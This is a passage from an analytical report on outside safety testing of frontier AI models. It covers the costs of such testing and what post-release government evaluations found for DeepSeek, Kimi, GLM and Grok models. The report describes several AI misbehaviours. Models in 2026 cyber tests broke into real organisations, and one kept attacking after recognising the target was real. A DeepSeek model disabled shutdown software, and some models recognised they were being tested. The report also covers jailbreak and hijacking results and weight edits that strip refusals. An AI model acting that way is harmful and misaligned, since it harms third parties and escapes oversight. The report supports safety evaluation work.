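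Mistral has also made more relevant promises than most of the Chinese companies. Like Z.ai, it signed the international commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and it later signed the EU's code of practice. The code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed. Mistral may have relied on one of these exceptions, or commissioned tests and kept them private.

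Chinese developers are therefore not the only ones that report no outside testing. Mistral, like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, releases its main models with open weights, so openness is a more promising explanation than nationality.

But open weights don't explain every case either. Z.ai reported outside testing of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, while Alibaba and xAI reported none for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4.1, whose weights they kept closed. Mistral is also smaller than the American developers and its models are less capable, so a lack of money or a belief that its models are harmless could explain just as well why it reported no outside testing.

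Mistral doesn't have to pass a state check like China's before launching a chatbot in Europe. Based on the public record, outsiders may have examined Mistral Large 3 less before its release than they examined the Chinese chatbots.

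## What does outside testing cost a developer?

Outside testing can take up a developer's time, expose its secrets and damage its reputation. Since July 2026 there has also been good evidence that it can go wrong and harm other organisations. Developers have said little in public about most of these drawbacks, so many claims about them come from outsiders guessing at companies' motives. The drawbacks are real for some developers, but they don't explain very well why a company that is about to publish its weights, or one that already shares unreleased models with benchmark partners, would avoid outside safety testing.

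| Cost | Has a developer stated it? | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No | None |
| Leaks of weights or secrets | Yes, as a reason to control what evaluators publish | Strangers used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview |
| Intelligence reaching rivals | Only as part of a general concern for confidentiality | None |
| Bad publicity | No | Press coverage of the 2026 test accidents |
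| Accidents during testing | Yes, after they happened | Several in 2026 |

The money spent on outside testing is probably minor for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline, and gives them free use of its models when they need it. It did not say how much it spends. Staff time may matter more. Anthropic once said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support on its side, but did not explain what that involved. The EU's code of practice also expects developers to give evaluators computing power and engineering help, which would be a bigger burden for Mistral than for Google.

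### Delay

The idea that testing is expensive because it delays a release comes from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, for example, argues that developers have an incentive to choose lenient tests that avoid "costly deployment delays". Developers do not appear to have said publicly that outside testing delayed a model, or that they skipped testing to save time.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay could matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records how long each model stays at the top. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks. Suppose that a release waits for the tests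 to finish and that the next leading model comes out on the same day regardless. The new model then loses this share of its time at the top:

| How long the release waits | Calculation | Share of a seven-week lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| No extra time, because testing runs alongside other work | 0 ÷ 7 | 0% |
| Two weeks | 2 ÷ 7 | 29% |
| Three weeks | 3 ÷ 7 | 43% |
| Four weeks, or the 20 business days in the EU code | 4 ÷ 7 | 57% |

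The share of a lead lost to waiting also depends on the model. A three-week wait would have shortened the 98-day lead of OpenAI's o1 by 21% and GPT-5's 61-day lead by 34%.

These percentages are probably too high for most releases, mainly because testing overlaps with other work. OpenAI, for example, gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 while it was still working on the model. A developer also needs time before a launch for its own safety tests, final fixes and marketing. Outside testing delays the release only if it takes longer than all this other work. Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad use inside the company, so they may instead have made staff wait longer for a better model.

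Most flagship models also aren't in first place when they come out, so a delay for testing could lose their developers some sales but not the lead. On Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro came out behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had both been released two weeks earlier. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.7 both came out behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Grok 4 never led either, because o3-pro held first place from June 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August.

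A model that takes the lead often takes it from another model by the same company. OpenAI held first place for at least 17 weeks in 2025, with o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro. If it had released GPT-5 three weeks later, o3-pro would have stayed in first place in the meantime. The median lead for a model is seven weeks, but a company's lead can last much longer. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so customers may not notice every change.

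A developer can't plan for the delay that follows a bad result. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in the final week, the developer has to fix it, release the model with it or postpone the launch. The fault causes that delay, though, rather than the test, and it remains in the model if the developer skips the test.

Developers can limit the rest of the delay by starting evaluators on early checkpoints and agreeing on an end date. Releasing the model before the evaluators finish, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, saves the most time but defeats much of the purpose.

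Open-weight developers have less to lose from a delay when competing for first place in the whole field. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. But open-weight developers also compete closely with each other. Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released important models between 7 and 24 April 2026. DeepSeek V4 came out four days after Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and has a slightly lower score. If DeepSeek had waited three more weeks, its model might have received much less attention, so a wish to avoid delay is a more plausible explanation for its behaviour than the four-month gap suggests.

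Delay is a weaker explanation for xAI's limited outside testing. A safety evaluator could have tested Grok 4.6 at the same time as the benchmark partners, and the unnamed hacking evaluators may have done so.

### Leaks of weights or secrets

OpenAI has come closest to saying that outside testing puts a developer's confidential information at risk. It still lets outsiders test its models, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it controls what evaluators publish about the pre-release period to protect confidential information.

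How much an evaluator could leak depends on what the developer gives it.

| What the evaluator receives | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|
| Answers through an API | The model's existence, its abilities and perhaps its release date |
| The model's full reasoning | Also examples of how it solves problems, which a rival could use to train its own model |
| Log-probabilities | Also clues to the model's size and design |
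| Details of the safeguards | Also hints on how to get past them |
| Weights | The model itself |

An evaluator that works through an API does not hold the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers. A thief with the evaluator's password could use the model until the developer cut off access, but could not copy the weights this way. Someone who did steal the weights could run the model indefinitely, retrain it to remove its refusals and pass it on. No developer in the 2026 survey reported giving an outside evaluator the weights.

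A leak of the model's reasoning is a more realistic worry because evaluators often need to see it, as Apollo Research did with Muse Spark and UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.7. Companies may hide the full reasoning from customers, partly so that rivals can't train on it. An evaluator's transcripts are therefore worth stealing, although a few thousand would be far less useful than the weights.

One documented leak may have involved an evaluator. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor,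 an AI training company, to locate the model. It gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg's source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was probably genuine. The contractor's name is not public, and "evaluates" could mean that its staff rated ordinary answers. There is no public evidence that the contractor did safety testing. The group had access to the model, but nobody has reported that it took the weights. No known case involves a safety evaluator leaking a developer's weights or training methods.

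Evaluators also made up a small part of the group with access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered the preview to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure their own software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The public had first learned of the model through a separate security lapse that left details about it in an open database. A single evaluator with a few named accounts adds little to that exposure.

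A developer can reduce the risk by giving each tester a separate login that expires, watching for unusual use and keeping the model on its own servers. A non-disclosure agreement helps against careless talk, but it would not have stopped someone at a contractor from sharing a password. The EU code requires evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

Open-weight developers have little to lose if an evaluator leaks their weights. DeepSeek published V4's weights and a long technical report describing its architecture. If an evaluator had leaked the weights two weeks earlier, DeepSeek would have lost the surprise of its launch and two weeks of control over weights it was about to publish. The same applies to Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral when they publish their weights. Alibaba and xAI have more reason to be cautious about the flagship models they keep closed, but they could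 protect those weights by giving evaluators only API access.

### Intelligence reaching rivals

A leak to a competitor can hurt a developer even if it never becomes public. Evaluators often work for several competing companies, so the same people may see two companies' unreleased models in the same month. An evaluator's employee who knows that one company's next model is much better at coding could mention it to a friend at another, or take a job there. There is no public evidence that this has happened through a safety evaluator.

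The clearest example of a shared evaluator is Irregular, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. The three have used the same firm despite competing for the same customers, so they presumably think its contracts and internal controls are good enough.

Anything a rival learned would also go out of date quickly. A competitor can't train a new frontier model in the two or three weeks before a launch, but it could change its marketing or move its own release. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. This may have been a coincidence, but it shows why a company might want to keep its launch date secret.

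Contracts can forbid an evaluator from using one client's results in another client's project, and the evaluator can assign different staff to each client. The developer can also withhold information the evaluator doesn't need. For example, an evaluator can measure whether a model can break into a network without knowing the model's price, release date or training method.

xAI showed Grok 4.6 to Cognition, a competitor, so fear of rivals doesn't seem to have kept it from sharing the model. It also had Scale AI, in which Meta has a 49% stake, run a refusal test, though perhaps only after the release. Benchmark partners learn how good the model is at paid work, which is what a competitor would most like to know. A safety evaluator that tests refusals or biology learns much less of commercial value.

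Open-weight developers risk losing only a few weeks of advantage through outside testing, because every competitor can download the model, study it and build on it after release.

### Bad publicity

Fear of embarrassment is a plausible reason for a developer to avoid outside testing. An evaluator may find that its model lies or helps with crimes more often than competitors' models do, and a written warning could be awkward in a later lawsuit because it would show what the developer knew. No developer has given this reason, but a company with this motive would be unlikely to admit it.

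Publicity can make a problem look worse, as the coverage of Anthropic's test accidents in July 2026 shows. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models "broke out" of what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Anthropic said that someone had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models had not needed to break out. Both accounts describe a serious failure, but Fortune's suggests that the models were trying to escape. Although Anthropic had found the incidents itself and chosen to publish them, it could not control how people described them.

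Developers already have a lot of protection from bad publicity before a release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide what their model cards say about outside tests, though OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in its summaries first. As long as the US government's testing centre publishes nothing, a developer that works with it faces almost no risk of an embarrassing report. Bug bounties can be secret too. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated all of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, and it required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential.

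Some alarming results may help a developer's image. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic promoted Mythos partly by describing how good it was at finding security holes, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". A dangerous ability can still impress customers, but a weak safeguard is just a defect, so a developer worried about its image has more to fear from tests of refusals and deception than from tests of hacking skill.

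Avoiding outside testers before release gives an open-weight developer little protection from bad publicity, because anyone can test the model afterwards. An early test under a non-disclosure agreement would at least give the developer time to fix any problems it finds. But a developer might reasonably expect a critical report to get less attention weeks after the launch than on the same day.

xAI takes a similar risk with its benchmark partners, who could find that Grok is worse than its competitors. But it may be able to leave disappointing scores out of its announcements, and a good score helps to sell the model, which a good safety result seldom does. Of the five costs, bad publicity is therefore the one that best explains why a company would welcome benchmark partners and avoid safety evaluators.

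### Accidents during testing

Until July 2026, few people outside the industry worried that a safety test could harm someone. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following weeks Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI reported incidents of their own.

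| Models under test | Whose test environment | How they reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Apparently OpenAI's own | An unknown security flaw | They reached Hugging Face's systems |
| Three Anthropic models, in the first three incidents it disclosed | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | They gained access to three organisations' systems |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | It got into an outside organisation's systems |
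| OpenAI models, in a case reported on 4 August | Irregular's | Misconfiguration | They attacked an outside network |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI's | UK AISI had given it access deliberately | It took unauthorised actions online |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. In all six, the model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model that the network was a simulation with no internet connection, but the model could in fact reach the internet.

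Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack.

In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The third model, an internal research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. None of the three models used sophisticated techniques, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

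Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, also in a test the same partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a much larger search, and Anthropic said it had found no other cases as serious. According to The Record, Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been, so the total across all companies is unknown.

#### Whose configuration failed

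The faulty configuration was in Irregular's test environment, but Anthropic shares the responsibility. Anthropic wrote that the two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access and that neither had known about the open connection. It added that both could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and read the logs more carefully. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm had believed the fictional company's name did not belong to anyone, and blames human oversight for the match with a real website.

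The same fault seems to have affected other clients. ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta incident arose from the same issue in the test environment. The Record noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all blamed some form of misconfiguration. Each had an interest in blaming the environment rather than its own model.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own behaviour). By 31 August it had also acknowledged two alignment problems, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*: motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because an open connection explains how Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising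 that the company was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration. Evaluators sometimes want a live connection because a model may perform differently in a sealed environment. But a more realistic test also lets the model do more damage if it goes beyond the task.

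#### What the accidents cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It resumed in-house tests fairly soon but kept outside tests of unreleased models on hold for what it called "several weeks". Reuters reported that Anthropic had resumed the outside tests with new safeguards by 31 August, so the pause lasted at most 39 days, nearly twice as long as the longest period of access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had reported giving evaluators. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and moved 150 product engineers to security work.

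Anthropic continued to work with outsiders afterward. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with wide access to its transcripts. It also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Other measures take little effort, such as confirming that a test network is sealed and telling the model exactly which systems it may attack.

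The incidents also showed that Claude Opus 4.7 was tested in an environment that Irregular built, although UK AISI is the only outside evaluator Anthropic named for that model. Anthropic may have run the test itself with Irregular's materials, or the test may have come after the model's release in mid-April. Still, a reader of the model card could not have known that Irregular was involved.

Part of this risk exists no matter who does the testing. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have begun in OpenAI's own tests, so a developer that keeps its hacking tests in-house can have the same kind of accident. Working with an outside firm adds another risk, because each side can assume the other has checked the connection. And since a few evaluators serve most of the industry, one firm's mistake can affect three competing developers.

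Fear of accidents can't explain most of the gaps in testing described so far, because the accidents were disclosed after those models came out. Grok 4.1, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 were all released before 21 July 2026. The first Grok model after the disclosures was Grok 4.6, and SpaceXAI reported outside testing of its hacking ability. The accidents also happened in tests where models had access to computers and instructions to attack something. A developer that considered such tests too risky could still ask outsiders to test its model's knowledge of biology or its refusals.

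Open-weight developers face the same danger during a test, but skipping the test doesn't remove it. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to the internet and tell it to attack a network, with no safeguards and nobody watching. xAI's benchmark partners also run Grok on long computer tasks, some of which could go wrong, although these tasks don't normally ask the model to break into anything.

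### Objections that developers have stated

xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, the developers that report the least testing, have said almost nothing about why, and they don't appear to have published any objection to outside testing. The complaints on record come mostly from companies that do allow it, and concern confidentiality, the work of supporting evaluators and, since July, the security of evaluators' systems.

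Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, raised a different concern at a conference in 2024. He warned that AI policies could become fragmented unless governments found a common approach, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to an unconfirmed report, he also complained that year about companies having to go through separate tests in each jurisdiction.

The complaint is reasonable whether or not Clegg made it. A developer that sells its model in many countries could face similar questions about hacking and biology from several governments, each with its own contract, security rules and deadline. Governments could reduce this burden by accepting each other's results. But the complaint is only about repeated government testing, so it doesn't explain why Meta also reported no test of Llama 4 by a private firm.

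## What did tests after release find in models with little outside testing before it?

In September 2025, US government evaluators reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to misuse, and to turn against their own users, than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten months later they reported better results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which resisted some attacks very well. Although these findings are good evidence about the models, they are weak evidence that outside testing before release makes models safer. Almost every published comparison is between Chinese open-weight models and American models, most of which have closed weights, so it is hard to separate the effects of nationality, openness and outside testing.

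Tests after release have covered a model's abilities, whether it refuses harmful requests, how well it resists hijacking and how it answers political questions. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions, which Gray Swan tried on Muse Spark. It mainly harms the person using the model, whereas the harm from a failure to refuse falls mainly on other people.

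### DeepSeek's 2025 models

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, used 19 benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST published the findings in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By then R1 had been public for eight months, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

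In the hijacking test, which took place in a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so it doesn't show how often the American models failed.

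CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak added. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek's own safety report on R1 makes CAISI's 94% result more believable. The tests and model versions differ, but DeepSeek also found the original R1 very easy to jailbreak without the company's filter and much harder with it, even though it had every reason to defend its model. CAISI's figure is therefore probably a fair description of the model that people download, but not of DeepSeek's own chatbot.

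NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That matters to someone who uses the models to learn about Taiwan, but it has little to do with whether outside safety testers should have tested them before release.

The R1 results are now mostly history, since DeepSeek has released V4 and V4.1. CAISI's next two reports said much less about safety.

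### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, the web-application hacking test, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, another hacking test, it scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

CAISI also measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English and rarely in Spanish or Arabic. The difference between languages fits China's content rules for domestic chatbots. CAISI published no results on refusals or hijacking for this model.

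CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May that covered only abilities and cost. CAISI used nine benchmarks and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. On CAISI's own hacking benchmark, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

That left open whether V4 Pro had the same weaknesses as R1-0528. In July, CAISI partly answered this when it used V4 as a comparison model in its report on GLM-5.2.

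### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5, and it is unknown whether it commissioned any for GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

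GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI first sent the model 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. An attacker could therefore get its help without a jailbreak by not saying why they want an exploit.

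In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would count against GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation with a similar overall result. In that evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in ability but much further behind on safety.

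Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

One of their tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

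UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without further human help once someone told it to and gave it initial access. They tested this in a simulation with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network could be much harder to attack. On a separate set of 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was being able to run any code it chose on the target. The best American models achieved this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

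The five evaluations cover quite different ground:

| Model and report date | Time since release | Abilities | Refusals | Hijacking | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 8 months for R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 5 weeks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 1 week | Yes | No | No | No |
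| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About a month | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 week | Hacking only | Hacking only | No | No |

The evaluators twice published within a week, but both times they left out most of the safety tests. The Kimi K3 assessment was limited partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A user who adopts a model on release day may therefore wait a month or more for a full outside safety assessment, if one comes at all.

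### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), UK AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

UK AISI tested open-weight models on individual hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It warned that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Attackers can also run open-weight models cheaply and easily get past their safeguards.

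CAISI's estimates are close to UK AISI's. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a little over four months earlier. Its estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly outside UK AISI's range, but it covers maths, science and software as well as hacking. The agreement is useful because CAISI has a clearer interest in the result than UK AISI does.

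### An American evaluator of Chinese models

The US government wants American AI to beat Chinese AI, and the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has said so when publishing CAISI's results. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

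The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* similarly criticized the V4 Pro report, arguing that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models is growing, while Artificial Analysis's index shows that it has stayed fairly steady.

There are still some good reasons to trust CAISI's measurements. For V4 Pro, CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also published findings that favored Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2, whose developer is on a US trade blacklist, withstood every public hijacking attack.

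Some of the largest gaps come from tests that outsiders can't repeat. On PortBench, a private software test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of advanced school maths problems, both scored 96%. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the questions, which may explain why V4 Pro did worse on PortBench, but it also stops readers from checking CAISI's result.

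CAISI's choice of models is a more serious problem than its scoring. For the safety comparisons it used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most established outside testing programmes. It did not use Grok, Meta's Llama 4 or a Mistral model. An American model with no reported outside testing might have done just as badly as the Chinese models, but a reader could easily conclude that Chinese models are unsafe because they are Chinese.

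Evaluations by Chinese groups could help correct for national bias, and one appeared in October 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests. However, the model sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down, though far less often when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

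According to Geo News, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or private access, so the group was more financially independent than many evaluators that test models before release. But it could use only the public API, and the model often seemed to recognise the tests. Testing began on 4 October, but DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so the earliest tests probably involved older versions. The published comparison was with other DeepSeek models, so it shows that DeepSeek's models improved but not how they compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

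### The missing tests of Grok

No comparable government evaluation of Grok 4 or a later Grok model is publicly known. The benchmark partners' results provide little evidence of whether the Grok models refuse dangerous requests. xAI's own hijacking figures came from a different test, so they can't be compared with CAISI's results for DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms put xAI, an American developer, below Z.ai and Alibaba, which are Chinese. The grades are weak evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests, but they suggest that an American developer can do worse than Chinese ones.

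Testing Grok would be especially useful because its flagship models have closed weights and an American developer. If Grok 4.5, for which SpaceXAI reported no outside safety testing, failed CAISI's tests as badly as R1-0528 did, nationality and open weights would look like poor explanations for R1-0528's failures. CAISI signed an agreement with xAI in May 2026 and could run this comparison.

### What the shared tests prove

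The fairest evidence comes from evaluators who gave the same test to models that had little outside testing before release and models that had more. In the second group, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each had several outside testers before release, and Anthropic also uses outside testers regularly.

| Test | Chinese model | American models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% | 86 points |
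| Hijacking attempts that worked | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American frontier models | 12 times more likely |
| Score for developing exploits | GLM-5.2: 21% | Claude Opus 4.8: 38%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Claude Mythos Preview: 57% | 17 to 36 points |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | Kimi K3: 17 | The most capable models: 28.5 | 11.5 steps |

In the first two tests, a higher figure means a weaker defence, and the American models did much better. In the last two, a higher figure means more ability to cause harm, and the American models scored higher. Outside testing evidently didn't make them less able to attack a network, and nobody should expect it to. CAISI measured this ability using versions of the American models with their filters off, which the public can't use.

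The first two gaps are very large, but several causes could have produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on their own safety training and testing, which may matter more than outside testing. A company that cares enough about safety to hire outside evaluators probably also does more safety work in-house, so outside testing and in-house work would go together even if the outside tests changed nothing.

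Filters account for another part of the difference, at least in the GLM-5.2 report. When CAISI tested refusals, the American models had their usual filters on and the Chinese models had none. The results are a fair comparison of using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI with running GLM-5.2 on your own computer, but a poor measure of how carefully each developer trained its model.

Outside testing also doesn't easily explain GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. As far as the public record shows, Z.ai had no more outside testing done on this model than DeepSeek did on V4, yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than other open-weight models. The simplest explanation is that Z.ai trained its model better against these attacks. A developer can apparently fix much of this weakness without outside help.

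Outside testing before release doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The American models answered 8% of the jailbroken requests in 2025. UK AISI examined Claude Opus 4.7 before its release, but the model attacked a real company during one of the exercises Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Gray Swan found Muse Spark easier to hijack than its rivals, and Meta released the model anyway.

A stronger study would compare models from the same developer. Z.ai reported outside testing of GLM-4.6 and none of GLM-5, while SpaceXAI reported none of Grok 4.5 and some of Grok 4.6. Running the same refusal and hijacking tests on each pair would mostly remove the effects of nationality and company culture. The later model in each pair would still have newer training, which could also explain a difference in results.

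### What earlier testing could have changed

Open-weight developers can't rely on refusals the way closed developers can. CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals, for example with abliteration, which changes the model's weights so it stops refusing. CAISI tested only whether prompts could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

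An outside evaluator with early access to GLM-5.2 could have told Z.ai that the model never refused to write exploits. Z.ai could then have trained it to refuse more often. That would have stopped some careless or unskilled users, but a determined attacker could have undone the training after downloading the weights. The same warning would have been much more useful for a closed model such as Grok 4.5, because the developer keeps control of the safeguards.

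Resistance to hijacking is different because the person running the model wants to keep it. Someone who uses an agent to read their email has no reason to make it obey strangers. If an outside evaluator had found R1-0528's weakness before release and DeepSeek had fixed it, most users would have kept the fix, even though the open weights let them remove it. Hijacking is therefore one of the most useful things an outsider could test for in an open-weight model, though companies and writers on AI risk tend to focus more on weapons.

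A developer that learns about a dangerous ability can keep the weights closed, or delay their release until defenders have had time to prepare, but only if it learns about the ability before the weights are public. Learning about the ability doesn't by itself remove it.

Kimi K3's release shows how a developer could leave time for outside testing before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot offered the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. This report counts that as a post-release evaluation, but it could still have informed the decision to publish the weights, the only one Moonshot couldn't reverse. There is no public sign that Moonshot planned the gap for this purpose. An open-weight developer that deliberately left a gap of a few weeks could get many of the benefits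 of outside testing without giving anyone early access.

### Risks that begin before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm people outside the company while it is still secret. It said testing just before a launch suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys.

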